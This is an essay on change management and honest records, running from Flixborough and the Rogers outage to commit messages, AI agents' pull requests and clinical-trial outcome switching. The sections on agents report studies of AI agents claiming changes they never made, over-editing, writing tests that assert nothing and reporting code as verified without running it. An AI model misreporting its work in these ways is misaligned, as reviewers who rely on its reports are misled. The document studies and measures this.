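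Before restarting, staff filled the system with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm², slightly above the working pressure of 8.8, and looked for leaks. The British Standard required a strength test at more than 11 kg/cm², the pressure at which the safety valves opened. The court thought that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so prevented the disaster. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* notes that the bellows were likely to fail at a pressure slightly below the safety valves' setting, so the valves could not reliably protect them. Because the bypass had run for two months without obvious trouble, some experts argued that a smaller pipe nearby had split first, a theory the court examined at length and rejected.

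Richard Mundy points out in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, an article in the same magazine, that few people in 1974 were familiar with what is now called management of change. But a change-management form alone might not have helped. The job of works engineer was vacant, and the senior managers were chemical engineers with no training in mechanical engineering. If a form had asked them to justify the pipe, they would probably have written down their two calculations and thought that was enough.

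A form that had to go to a mechanical engineer would have been more useful. Nypro's staff could consult J. F. Hughes, a mechanical engineer at a subsidiary of the National Coal Board. Hughes told the court that, if asked, he would have kept the plant shut until somebody had inspected the other reactors and found out why the fifth had cracked. The court thought, but was not certain, that those extra days would have given staff time to notice at least some of the problems with the pipe.

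### The American rule and "replacement in kind"

The court recommended that companies design, build and test every modification to the same standards as the original plant. Eighteen years after the explosion, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). Under 29 CFR 1910.119(l), part of that rule, employers must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to any facilities that affect a hazardous process. They must also inform and train the people whose work the change affects.

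The Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change*, the state's version of the rule, lists five points that the procedures must address before any change.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", defined as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Suppose a pump moves solvent at 150°C, and the specification for its seal gives a size, a material and a temperature limit of 200°C. When the seal wears out, a fitter installs one from a different manufacturer that meets all three requirements. This is a replacement in kind, so the rule doesn't require the plant to treat it as a change, though most plants would log the repair.

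Suppose the store has only a seal of the right size but a different material, with a limit of 120°C. The seal fits, the pump runs, and the fitter plans to replace the seal on Monday. Using this seal is a change, even if only for a weekend. The table shows what the plant would have to settle before starting the pump, and what the same points would have required at Flixborough.

| Point in the rule | The weekend seal | The Flixborough bypass |
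|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | Evidence that this material resists the solvent below 120°C | Calculations for a bent pipe between two bellows |
| Effect on safety and health | What leaks, and who is nearby, if the seal fails | How much cyclohexane escapes if the pipe breaks |
| Changes to operating procedures | Keep the solvent below 100°C and check the seal every hour | Any new pressure limit, and regular inspection of the pipe |
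| Time period | Until noon on Monday | Until a sound reactor is back in place |
| Authorisation | The engineer responsible for pumps | A qualified mechanical engineer |

The rule lets the employer decide who must authorise a change. Nypro could have formally complied by naming the man who was then co-ordinating its engineers, even though his qualifications were mainly electrical and the court thought he should never have had the job.

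A more serious weakness of the exemption is that a fitter who thinks the second seal is the same as the first won't start a record, so nobody will see his reasoning. Weaver and Huang (2011), in *Controlling OSHA's Replacement In Kind*, a training course for engineers, list "essentially identical" and "functional equivalence" as terms that regulators use alongside "replacement in kind". These terms can lead to different judgements. The weekend seal could be called functionally equivalent because it does the same job as the old one until the solvent gets hot, and so could the bypass, because it did carry liquid from the fourth reactor to the sixth. Comparing the part with a written specification is a better test, because a second person can repeat it, but it works only if the specification is complete. If the specification gave only the seal's size, the wrong seal would pass.

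### Deviations in drug manufacturing

American drug manufacturers have a broader duty. Under 21 CFR 211.100(b), they must follow their written production procedures, document the work as they do it, and record and justify any deviation, however small.

If the procedure for a tablet says to mix the powder for 20 minutes, but a valve sticks and the operator mixes it for 26, she has to record the actual time and the reason. The extra time may do no harm, but if some tablets later dissolve too slowly, an investigator can check whether they came from batches mixed for too long. The chemical-plant rule probably would not cover a single slip like this, since neither the equipment nor the written procedure has changed.

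OSHA's rule makes people think before they act, which matters when a mistake could destroy the plant. It does little about improvisation, which the drug rule does cover. But under the drug rule, people may write the justification afterward, when they have a strong incentive to conclude that no harm was done.

Writing things down at the time also limits how much anyone can forget or tidy up. A rule like this would have required the night operator at Texas City to explain in writing why he had filled the tower past the level in the procedure. He might have written that everyone did it, and any manager who read the log would then have known about the practice.

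### How Rogers came to rate a dangerous change as low risk

Large computer networks change too often for senior engineers to study every change, so companies rate changes by risk and review the riskiest most closely. The Canadian telecoms company Rogers used an algorithm to rate them. On 8 July 2022, a change that the algorithm had rated "Low" cut off mobile and internet service to more than 12 million customers for about a day, and many could not reach the emergency number 911.

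Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, explains what happened. Rogers was six steps into a seven-step upgrade of its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. While tidying up the settings of some routers, the machines that direct traffic, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information those routers passed to the core routers. Without the filter, the core routers received far more than they could process. Rogers had set no limit on how much they would accept, and they began to fail within two minutes.

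Rogers had rated the first change in the series "High" risk and later ones "Medium". Its rating algorithm counted earlier successes in a change's favour, so the rating had fallen to "Low" by the sixth step. Staff therefore didn't need a laboratory test, closer scrutiny or senior approval. Xona Partners consider this contrary to industry norms, which treat a change to such a filter as high risk and require a laboratory test first.

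Five successful steps are some evidence that a team works carefully, but they provide no evidence about what happens when someone removes a filter that the earlier steps left alone. The Flixborough bypass also held for two months, at pressures it could withstand.

The "Low" rating therefore reflected how well the project had gone, but an approver needed to know how much damage this step could do. The published review omits the details of the change ticket, Rogers's term for the record of a change, so outsiders can't tell how well the engineers described the filter. Even an excellent description would have made little difference if the rating meant that nobody senior had to read it.

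Rogers also got too little help from the records after the network failed, and took about 14 hours to find the cause. It had made several changes in the same overnight maintenance period, and its incident team suspected two of them. Technicians first focused on the core routers, where the symptoms were, rather than the routers where staff had deleted the filter. An hour after the outage began, Rogers's chief technology officer was warning competitors about possible cyberattacks.

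To reach the routers, engineers needed the network that had just failed. They also couldn't read the error logs and had trouble phoning one another because many of them used Rogers phones. These problems, rather than the records, may have caused most of the delay. Still, a line such as "This removes the limit on routes sent to the core. If core routers fail, restore the limit first" would have given them a place to start.

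Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. Xona Partners say the new one would have rated this change "High", but they add that it is complex and that only experience will show how well it works. Rogers also set limits on the core routers to prevent a similar flood. These limits seem more dependable than the new algorithm, since they work even when someone gets the rating wrong. In July 2024 the regulator, the CRTC, wrote in *Telecom* (2024) that Rogers had addressed the cause and had confirmed that it carried out Xona's further recommendations.

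### Do approval boards prevent failures?

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) contains the best-known evidence against sending more changes to an approval board after an outage like this. An approval board is a group outside the team that must agree before a change goes ahead. DORA is a research programme on software delivery and was then part of Google Cloud. Almost 1,000 people who work in or with software teams answered its survey that year.

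Respondents whose organisations required a board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the group DORA called low performers. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower failure rate, the share of changes that degrade a service and need fixing. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be among the best performers.

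DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to go wrong and harder to fix. It reports that its data support this. One sentence in the report, read literally, links heavy approval with fewer failures in earlier surveys, but this is probably a mistake because the surrounding text contradicts it.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against boards than it seems, because DORA defined low performers partly by how rarely they released software and how long a finished change took to reach users. Waiting for a board lengthens that time almost by definition, so boards would be linked to low performance even if they had no effect on quality. The finding on failure rates is more informative, but the survey's failure to find a benefit does not show that there is none.

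All the answers also came from one point in time, so the survey can't rule out that companies with fragile software set up boards because of their failures. DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to trouble by adding approvals. Companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, which DORA attributes both to heavy procedures and to systems so entangled that a change in one affects others. A survey like this can't easily separate the harm done by each.

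The respondents were also not a random sample. DORA recruited them through its own and its sponsors' contacts, mailing lists and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. The report's 3% margin of error allows for chance but not for bias from this kind of recruitment. The survey can support the claim that companies with boards tend to deliver more slowly and report no fewer failures. It would take a randomised trial to find out whether abolishing a board would make a company's software more reliable.

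Later evidence adds little. DORA's guidance for companies, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 survey. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) found that firms with the most effective change management automated more of their testing and relied much less on manual approval, but both companies sell automation tools.

These surveys hardly address a good argument for boards, which is that they may prevent rare disasters. A failure rate counts the Rogers outage the same as a broken button that someone fixes in ten minutes. If a board lets through the usual number of small faults but stops one disaster in ten years, its benefit won't show up in the percentage of changes that fail.

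People outside a team may also know something that nobody inside it does. DORA prefers review by a colleague on the same team, backed by automated tests, but at Flixborough several colleagues discussed the bypass and all missed the same problem. Hughes, the outsider, would at least have stopped the restart. At Rogers the change never had to go to higher approval, so the outage isn't evidence that higher approval fails. Software teams can reasonably rely on finding mistakes quickly because they can often undo a bad change in minutes, which a chemical plant can't do.

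DORA's criticism applies most strongly to boards that review every change. Such a board spends most of its time on harmless changes, and its members may be too far from the work to understand the others. DORA recommends that boards coordinate teams and decide large trade-offs, while the teams flag high-risk changes for closer review.

AI makes it harder still to review everything. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability. At Spotify, the number of code changes accepted each month more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). A board that read every change would have had to more than double its hours or spend less than half as long on each. Spotify responded to the increase by reviewing its controls, including testing, monitoring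 and its ability to undo changes.

### How much people should have to record

A broad duty to record is appealing after an accident in which an important record was missing, but it can also hide important changes among routine forms. Suppose a plant does 2,000 maintenance jobs a year, of which 50 are real changes. If every job needs a written answer about its effect on safety, "none" will be correct about 1,950 times. Fitters will learn to write it without thinking and engineers to approve it without reading, and the forms for the 50 real changes will look like the rest. A narrow duty produces fewer and better records, but when someone wrongly decides that a job is exempt, there is no record of it. Long lists of exceptions don't solve this, as Boeing's 50-page instruction showed.

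A reasonable compromise is to require little reporting for most work and detailed reporting for a few kinds of change. For an ordinary repair, the fitter would record only the part number and the specification the part meets when installing it. The five points would apply to any change that doesn't meet the specification, even a temporary one, and to any change that removes a safeguard. The level of reporting should depend on what the change affects, and neither the team's recent record of success nor the fitter's impression that the job is routine should lower it. No study has tested this arrangement against the alternatives, so the case for it rests on accidents like these and on common sense.

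The plant would also need to check the jobs that people have called exempt. An engineer could pick a random sample each year and compare each installed part with its specification. If 5% of the "replacements in kind" were really changes, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. If only 1% were, the same chance would require a sample of about 300. Checking that many would take one engineer a few weeks, which is much less work than having fitters write a detailed report on every part they replace.

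## Commit messages and pull-request descriptions

An engineer may have to open a pump to find out which seal a fitter installed, but a programmer can see the edits in the diff, so a commit message doesn't need to list them. The message is for what the diff can't contain, such as the reason for the change, the alternatives the author rejected, and the tests that nobody ran.

Suppose a diff changes how long a shop's website waits for the bank's reply from 10 seconds to 30. The diff doesn't show that slow replies were losing orders, that the author first tried sending the payment request a second time, which charged some customers twice, or that nobody has tested the new limit on a busy day. Next year, a colleague who doesn't know this and finds 30 seconds too long may set it back to 10 or try sending the request twice.

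### The Linux kernel's rules

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, email each proposed change, or patch, to the maintainers of that part of the code. The explanation in the email becomes the permanent commit message. The kernel's *Submitting patches* requires authors to start with the problem and its effect on users, to convince the reviewer that the problem is worth fixing. They must then explain in plain English what the patch does about it, so that the reviewer can check the code against the explanation. An author who claims that a patch makes the kernel faster must give numbers and also describe its drawbacks.

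The explanation has to make sense to a competent reader who has "long since forgotten the immediate details". It must also make sense without the earlier versions of the patch, because some reviewers never received them. Notes that matter only during the review, such as what changed since the second version, go below a line of three dashes. The software drops these notes when a maintainer accepts the patch.

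Each patch should contain one logical change. A bug fix and a speed improvement need separate patches even if they affect the same driver, while a single change that touches many files belongs in one. This makes patches easier to review and faults easier to find later. Programmers look for the commit that introduced a bug by bisecting, which means testing a version halfway through the suspect period, discarding the half that can't contain the fault, and repeating. Ten tests are enough to search 1,024 (2¹⁰) commits. If the commit they arrive at combines a fix, a tidy-up and a new feature, they still have to work out which one caused the bug, and they can't undo the commit without losing the other two.

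A patch that fixes a bug in an earlier commit should include a "Fixes" tag with the first 12 characters of that commit's identifier and its one-line summary. The tag helps reviewers see where the bug came from. It also helps maintainers of older Linux versions, because a version that never received the faulty commit doesn't need the fix.

Conventional Commits is a simpler convention that lets software read commit messages too. The author of a commit begins the message with a type, such as "fix" or "feat" (for a new feature), and adds "BREAKING CHANGE" if the commit will stop other people's programs from working with the new version. A release tool can then calculate the next version number. After version 2.4.1, a fix leads to 2.4.2, a feature to 2.5.0 and a breaking change to 3.0.0. Many users install small updates automatically, so an author who labels a breaking change "fix" can disrupt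 their programs. The format also does little to inform human readers, since "fix: change timeout" satisfies it without giving a reason.

### One message, line by line

Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, changed how kernel contributors acknowledge help from a large language model (LLM). They previously had to name the model in an "Assisted-by" tag.

| Part of the message | What the reader learns from it |
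|---|---|
| "coding-assistants: simplify attribution" | Which document the patch concerns, and roughly what it does |
| A complaint that naming models is "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and adds little useful information | The problem, and why Brauner thinks it worth fixing |
| "Change the requirement to simply: Assisted-by: LLM" | The change itself, worded as an order, as the kernel's rules ask |
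| "to capture the fact that an LLM was used" | What the shorter tag is still for |
| Signed-off-by: Christian Brauner | That he certifies his right to submit the work |
| Reviewed-by, with three names | Who examined the patch and found it acceptable |
| Message-ID | How to find the original email |
| Signed-off-by: Jonathan Corbet | Who passed the patch on towards the official version |
| Three dashes, a file name and the number 8 | That the patch changes eight lines of one file |

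The diff would show the old rule and the new one, but not the complaint about advertising. The commit message has no "Fixes" tag, presumably because Brauner was changing a policy rather than repairing a bug.

The message is weakest on what the change gives up. Brauner offers no evidence that model names are useless. If one model turned out to make a particular subtle mistake, maintainers might want to find every patch it had helped write, and they couldn't do that with the new tag. The reviewers may have considered this and thought it unimportant, but a later reader would have to search the mailing list to find out.

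### What programmers write

Most projects have looser standards for commit messages than the kernel. Tian and colleagues (2022) thought that a good message should explain what changed and why. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 44% of the messages in Tian's study, which covered five active open-source projects, lacked sufficient detail. It also cites a study of more than 23,000 projects on the hosting site SourceForge, in which 14% of messages were blank. Some short messages do no harm, since correcting a spelling mistake hardly needs justification. But comparisons between agents and people should take into account that people often leave out the reason for a change.

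Programmers also bundle unrelated changes into one commit. Herzig and Zeller (2013) studied how this distorts research that relies on commits. According to Zhang and colleagues, up to 20% of bug fixes contained several changes, and at least 16.6% of source files could be linked to the wrong bug reports as a result. Suppose a programmer repairs the login page and tidies up the sales report in the same commit, then writes "Fix login", which is true but omits the second change. A researcher who counts where bugs occur will wrongly count one in the sales report.

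In 2018 somebody used a commit message to hide an attack through event-stream, a popular JavaScript library. The commit added another package that contained code for stealing the keys to Bitcoin wallets. Zhang and colleagues write that the message described a routine update and that the theft went unnoticed for several months. The diff included the new package's name, but a reviewer would have had to open that package to find the malicious code.

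Agents make unnecessary changes too. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) removed each block of code from agents' patches in turn and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems used for testing agents, an average of 11% of the blocks in a patch were unneeded, and 89% of those changed how the program behaved. When asked to audit their own diffs, the agents found only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they flagged was needed. An agent is unlikely to warn a reviewer about an extra edit if it thinks the task required it.

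Reviewers reject changes for unintended side effects and overengineering. *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 commits that undid agents' work. These two problems accounted for 22.33% of the reasons, about the same share as code that didn't work properly.

### 23,247 pull requests by agents

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how often agents' descriptions fail to match their code. They collected 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents, all from GitHub projects that more than 100 users had starred, and gave each request a score:

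s = 0.3 · s_s + 0.4 · s_f + 0.3 · s_t

Here s_s measures whether the description is about as long as the amount of changed code would suggest. s_f measures whether the agent changed the types of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, and s_t measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues called a pull request highly inconsistent if its total was below 0.61.

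With these weights, the formula penalizes false claims more than omissions. If an agent writes that it added tests but changed no test file, s_f can fall to zero. The total then can't exceed 0.6, so the formula flags the pull request whatever its other scores. If an agent describes a 3,000-line change in one vague sentence, s_s can fall to zero, but the total can still reach 0.7, which is enough to pass.

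The formula flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%.

| Agent | Requests | Highly inconsistent | Acceptance rate if inconsistent | Acceptance rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
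| All five | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

The researchers read 974 pull requests and found 432 whose descriptions were at least partly inconsistent with the changes. In 45.4% of these, the agent claimed changes that it had not made. In another 22.0% it understated the scope of its changes, and in 18.8% it left placeholder or generic text. The most common fault varied by agent, with Copilot mostly claiming changes it had not made (74.0% of its cases) and Cursor mostly understating the scope (52.8%).

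These percentages don't show how common each fault is among agents' pull requests in general. The researchers chose 374 of the 974 because the formula had flagged them, and since the formula is strict about false claims, this selection probably raised the share of false claims.

### How reliable the 1.7% is

Two of the researchers also labelled 600 requests by hand to test the formula. About 74% of the requests it flagged were clearly inconsistent (precision 0.742), but it flagged only about 55% of the clearly inconsistent ones (recall 0.548). If both rates held for the whole collection, the true number of clearly inconsistent requests would be 406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550, or about 2.4%.

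Even that may be too low. The researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores, but nearly all the requests in the collection scored above the threshold, so even a low miss rate among those would mean many missed requests. If 3% of the 22,841 unflagged requests were misleading, that would be 685, more than the formula flagged in total. Gong and colleagues also tried a language model that compares the meaning of the description with the code. It flagged 60% of all requests, but only about 8% of its warnings in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

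The 1.7% is therefore best read as a rough count of a few obvious kinds of mismatch. Gong and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute figure. The agents' ranking is more dependable because it stayed the same when they changed the threshold. However, two inconsistent pull requests by Claude Code are too few to establish much.

### Plans that look like false claims

Copilot's high rate may have an innocent explanation. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025) explains that Copilot opened a draft pull request as soon as it started work and, until October 2025, used the user's prompt as the initial title. It wrote a summary of its changes only when it finished. If the agent crashed or the user lost interest before then, the pull request might still have a title such as "Add a dark theme" but contain no code.

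Gong and colleagues seem to have seen many such cases, because they advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for "WIP" (work in progress) or phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". They don't report how many of the false claims were abandoned plans, although counting the empty diffs would give a good idea. A plan still misleads anyone who mistakes it for a report, but the solution is to label plans clearly or to open the request only once there is some code.

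Gong and colleagues' 8.7% figure describes an earlier version of Copilot, because the pull requests they studied date from no later than the summer of 2025. Since 30 July 2025, Copilot has updated its pull-request titles and descriptions as it responds to feedback, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025). Since March 2026, it has also been able to write code before opening a pull request (GitHub, *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026).

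### Why reviewers accepted so few

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with inconsistent descriptions and 80.0% of the others. Most of the gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 inconsistent requests. Reviewers accepted only eight of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. Codex accounts for most of the remaining gap. For Cursor, Devin and Claude Code, the difference could be due to chance.

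If many of Copilot's pull requests were unfinished, reviewers would have rejected them whatever the description said. Gong and colleagues still found that pull requests with inconsistent descriptions were more likely to be rejected after controlling for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they did not measure whether the agent had finished the job.

Pull requests are often rejected without explanation. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected requests, 109 of them written by people, and found no explanation in 67.9%. None of the reasons they identified was a misleading description. The coding agent Devin closed some of its own requests after a week without activity. Some users had never meant to use the code, including one who wrote, "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this."

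The figures for delay are also shaky. Gong and colleagues report that accepted requests took an average of 55.8 hours if they were inconsistent and 16.0 hours otherwise. Their breakdown by agent covers only 112 of the 115 inconsistent requests that reviewers accepted, and those 112 average about 34 hours. To produce the overall figure, the remaining three must have averaged more than a month. Gong and colleagues describe the difference of about 40 hours as wasted, but a request can wait for days without anyone working on it. Inconsistent requests received fewer reviews and comments than the others.

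Pooling different agents can also create a misleading link between description length and acceptance. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' pull requests to speed up slow code, and finds that description length made no detectable difference within each agent's own requests. Across all agents, rejected requests had longer descriptions than accepted ones, but Codex typically writes about 40 words and Copilot about 390, and reviewers accepted Codex's work more often.

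### Agents compared with people

Gong and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their study can't show whether agents describe their changes better or worse than programmers do. Two other studies used the same collection of agents' pull requests and added a human group.

In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared samples of 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by people. To judge the commit messages, they had a language model write a message from each diff and measured how close the real one was in meaning. The median score was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. Pham and Ghaleb also compared each pull-request description with the commit messages in that request, and here people scored slightly higher, with 0.88 against 0.86 for agents. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single commits precisely but struggle to combine several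 into a coherent summary.

The first half of that conclusion is plausible, although two messages by AI models may be similar in style whether or not they are accurate. The second half is doubtful. In the full collection, at least half of the agents' pull requests contained only one commit, so there was often nothing to combine. The score for whole pull requests also leaves out the code, so an agent would score well if it made the same false claim in its commit message and its description, and might score worse if it used the description to add the reason for the change.

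Pham and Ghaleb suggest that maintainers give short descriptions extra scrutiny. Given the difference in description length between Codex and Copilot, that rule might mostly flag Codex's pull requests, which reviewers accept most often.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared descriptions with diffs in 24,014 accepted pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. On one measure of similarity in meaning, agents' descriptions averaged 0.94 and people's averaged 0.93. They call the agents' descriptions "generally coherent" with the edits.

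This is compatible with what Gong and colleagues found, since a small share of bad descriptions would hardly affect the average. Ogenrwot and Businge also looked only at accepted requests, which excludes 291 of the 406 that Gong and colleagues flagged. They didn't report how a description scores against the diff from a different request, so it is hard to judge the 0.94. A description can also be about the same subject as the code and still be wrong. For example, "Adds a check for expired cards" and "Removes the check for expired cards" are very similar texts that describe opposite changes.

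Together, the two studies are fair evidence that agents in 2025 wrote descriptions about as relevant to their code as people's were. Neither tested whether the descriptions were true.

### What a comparison with the diff can catch

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether models can detect false commit messages. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite messages from 50,000 commits in Apache, a large family of open-source projects, to introduce one of seven kinds of error. After removing doubtful cases, they had 32,160 accurate messages and 19,967 false ones. They then gave six open models each message with its diff and asked whether the two matched.

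On average, the models caught 64% of the false messages and wrongly flagged 14% of the accurate ones. The model with the highest overall accuracy, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, caught 80% and wrongly flagged 11%. The researchers report that the models were better at recognising false messages than accurate ones, but their breakdown by type of error shows the opposite, so they seem to have swapped the two labels.

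| Error in the message | Caught by gpt-oss-20B | Average of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| An extra change that the author did not make | 96% | 66% |
| The wrong file | 90% | 73% |
| The wrong component | 88% | 69% |
| The wrong function name | 83% | 61% |
| A significant change left out | 81% | 64% |
| The wrong action, such as "add" for "remove" | 75% | 66% |
| The wrong purpose | 52% | 47% |

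Invented changes and omissions, the two most common faults in Gong and colleagues' hand-labelled requests, can be detected to a useful degree because the diff contains the evidence. A wrong purpose is much harder to spot. One false message about a change to Apache Doris, a database, gave improved monitoring as the reason for removing a debugging line. The programmer had removed it because it could cause a fault. None of the ways in which Zhang and colleagues asked the question exposed the error. Nothing in the diff contradicts the false reason, so a careful human reviewer would probably have believed it too.

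The test probably makes the task look easier than it is. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to filter the false messages as well, and dropped those it couldn't distinguish from an accurate description, which removed many of the subtler errors. The commits were also small, averaging 36 changed lines. But the models were from 2025, and current ones should do better.

False alarms are a serious problem when misleading descriptions are rare. If 200 of 10,000 pull requests had misleading descriptions, a checker as good as gpt-oss-20B would catch about 160 of them, but would also flag more than 1,000 of the 9,800 accurate ones. Only about one warning in eight would be correct, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore them. For half of the warnings to be correct, the checker could wrongly flag no more than about 1.6% of accurate descriptions. Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't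 necessarily reduce false alarms. With another model, Kimi-K2, it raised the share of false messages caught from 85% to 92%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 17% to 22%.

Simple checks that need no language model are a better place to start. Software can reliably detect an empty diff, a file that the description names but the agent never changed, or a claim of new tests in a pull request with no test files.

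### Claims about tests

A description can pass all of those checks and still mislead a reviewer about testing. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, found that some of the test files agents write run the code without checking the result. Such a test passes unless the program crashes. "Added tests for the payment page" could accurately describe the diff even if the tests couldn't detect a wrong price. Banik concludes that counting test files greatly overestimates how well agents have checked their work.

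Software can look for those missing checks in the test files, but the diff doesn't show whether anyone ran the tests. *VeeReview* (2026) points out that a lack of test evidence in a pull request doesn't prove that no one tested the change. A programmer may have tried it by hand and not mentioned it. To check a claim about testing, a reviewer needs the log of what the agent did.

*AgentSWE* (2026) made that comparison with newer models, which had to build or modify other AI agents. It counted a final report as unsupported only if the records contradicted it. Six of the reports on newly built agents were unsupported. In four of those, the model claimed that its code worked or that it had verified the code, but it had never run the final version. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required reports in both of its test cases, but the file it delivered differed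 from every version it had run. These are end-of-task reports rather than pull-request descriptions, so their rate can't be compared with the 1.7%, but they show that the problem persisted in models newer than the 2025 agents.

The Linux kernel project first published its document on AI assistants with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The current version, *AI Coding Assistants*, requires an assistant that finds a bug to try to reproduce it, write a fix, and build and test the fix. A step headed "Indicate what could not be done" requires the assistant to state explicitly if it couldn't reproduce the bug or test the fix, because maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". The assistant may not add a "Signed-off-by" line, since only a person can certify the right to submit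 the work, and that person takes full responsibility for it.

Submitters have disclosure duties too. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks them to explain which tools and prompts they used, for which parts of the patch, and how they tested the result. This applies even if AI wrote only the commit message. That makes sense because a model given only the finished diff can only infer the reason for the change, and its explanation may be as plausible and as wrong as the one about monitoring.

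A GitHub project can include similar questions in a pull-request template. Copilot has been able to follow these templates since November 2025 (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now supports pull request templates*, 2025), though an agent can fill one in as mechanically as a person can. To test whether such questions work, researchers could give agents tasks in which the test software is broken and compare how many disclose the problem with and without the question "What could you not test?"

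The project doesn't need to rely on the agent's word for some claims. The software that runs the agent records when the agent last edited each file and last ran the tests. If the last edit came after the last test run, the agent can't have tested the final version, and the software could add this to the pull-request description. The agent would still have to explain why it made the change and which alternatives it rejected.

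## Undeclared changes to clinical trial outcomes

A reviewer can check a pull-request description against the diff. Doctors reading a clinical trial report can't see everything the researchers did, but they can often compare the report with a plan the researchers made public before the trial began. The most important part of that plan is the list of outcomes, the measurements that will show whether the treatment worked, such as deaths within a year or a pain score after a month.

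### Picking the best of ten outcomes

A trial usually has one or two primary outcomes, which it is mainly meant to test, and a longer list of secondary ones. Suppose a new painkiller does nothing, and researchers measure ten outcomes, including pain after one week, pain after four weeks, sleep and days off work. For each one, there is a 5% chance that luck alone will produce a convincing benefit. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes the drug look effective is

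1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Researchers who named pain after four weeks in advance, and stuck to it, would have a 5% chance of a false success. If they wait for the results and then present sleep as the main outcome because it came out best, they have a 40% chance. Every number in their report may be correct, but a reader who doesn't know about the other nine outcomes will still think the risk was 5%. (Real outcomes overlap, since people in less pain sleep better, so the true figure would be somewhat below 40%.)

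Researchers can get a similar effect from a single outcome by changing its definition. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, describe a reanalysis that applied eight definitions of bleeding to the data from one trial. The treatment cut the odds of bleeding by 77% under one definition and by 6% under another, and the 6% reduction could easily have been chance. The reanalysis didn't show that the trial's own researchers had chosen their definition to suit the results.

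Some changes are sensible. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives the example of a trial whose primary outcome was death from any cause. Fewer patients died than expected, so the trial would have been too small to detect a difference. The researchers added a second primary outcome, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart and circulatory problems, and explained why in their report. The board that noticed the low death rate did not know which patients were getting which treatment, so a reader has little reason to suspect that anyone chose the new outcome to make the treatment look better.

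### The CONSORT rule

CONSORT is a checklist, first published in 1996, of what the report of a randomised trial should contain. The 2010 version included "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". The current version, set out in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), covers important changes to any part of the trial, including unplanned outcomes or analyses, with reasons. It also includes where readers can find the protocol, which is the full plan of the trial, and the statistical analysis plan.

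The new wording covers more of the trial, but the word "important" lets authors decide which changes are worth declaring. According to the explanatory document, authors should also report when changes were made, because a change made after researchers have seen the results is more suspect than one made before.

Researchers have often ignored the duty to declare changes to trial outcomes. The same document cites two comparisons of protocols with published reports, covering 150 trials. Primary outcomes differed in 62% of the trials in one comparison and 40% in the other, and none of the 150 reports mentioned a change.

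### What COMPare found

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015. CONSORT's website listed all five journals as endorsing its guidelines. For each trial, the team looked for a public protocol dated before the trial began. If there was none, they used the trial's entry in a public registry, where researchers record their planned outcomes with a date. Two researchers checked each report and its appendices against the plan, and a senior colleague then repeated the work. They counted any change that the authors had declared as correct reporting, whatever the reason.

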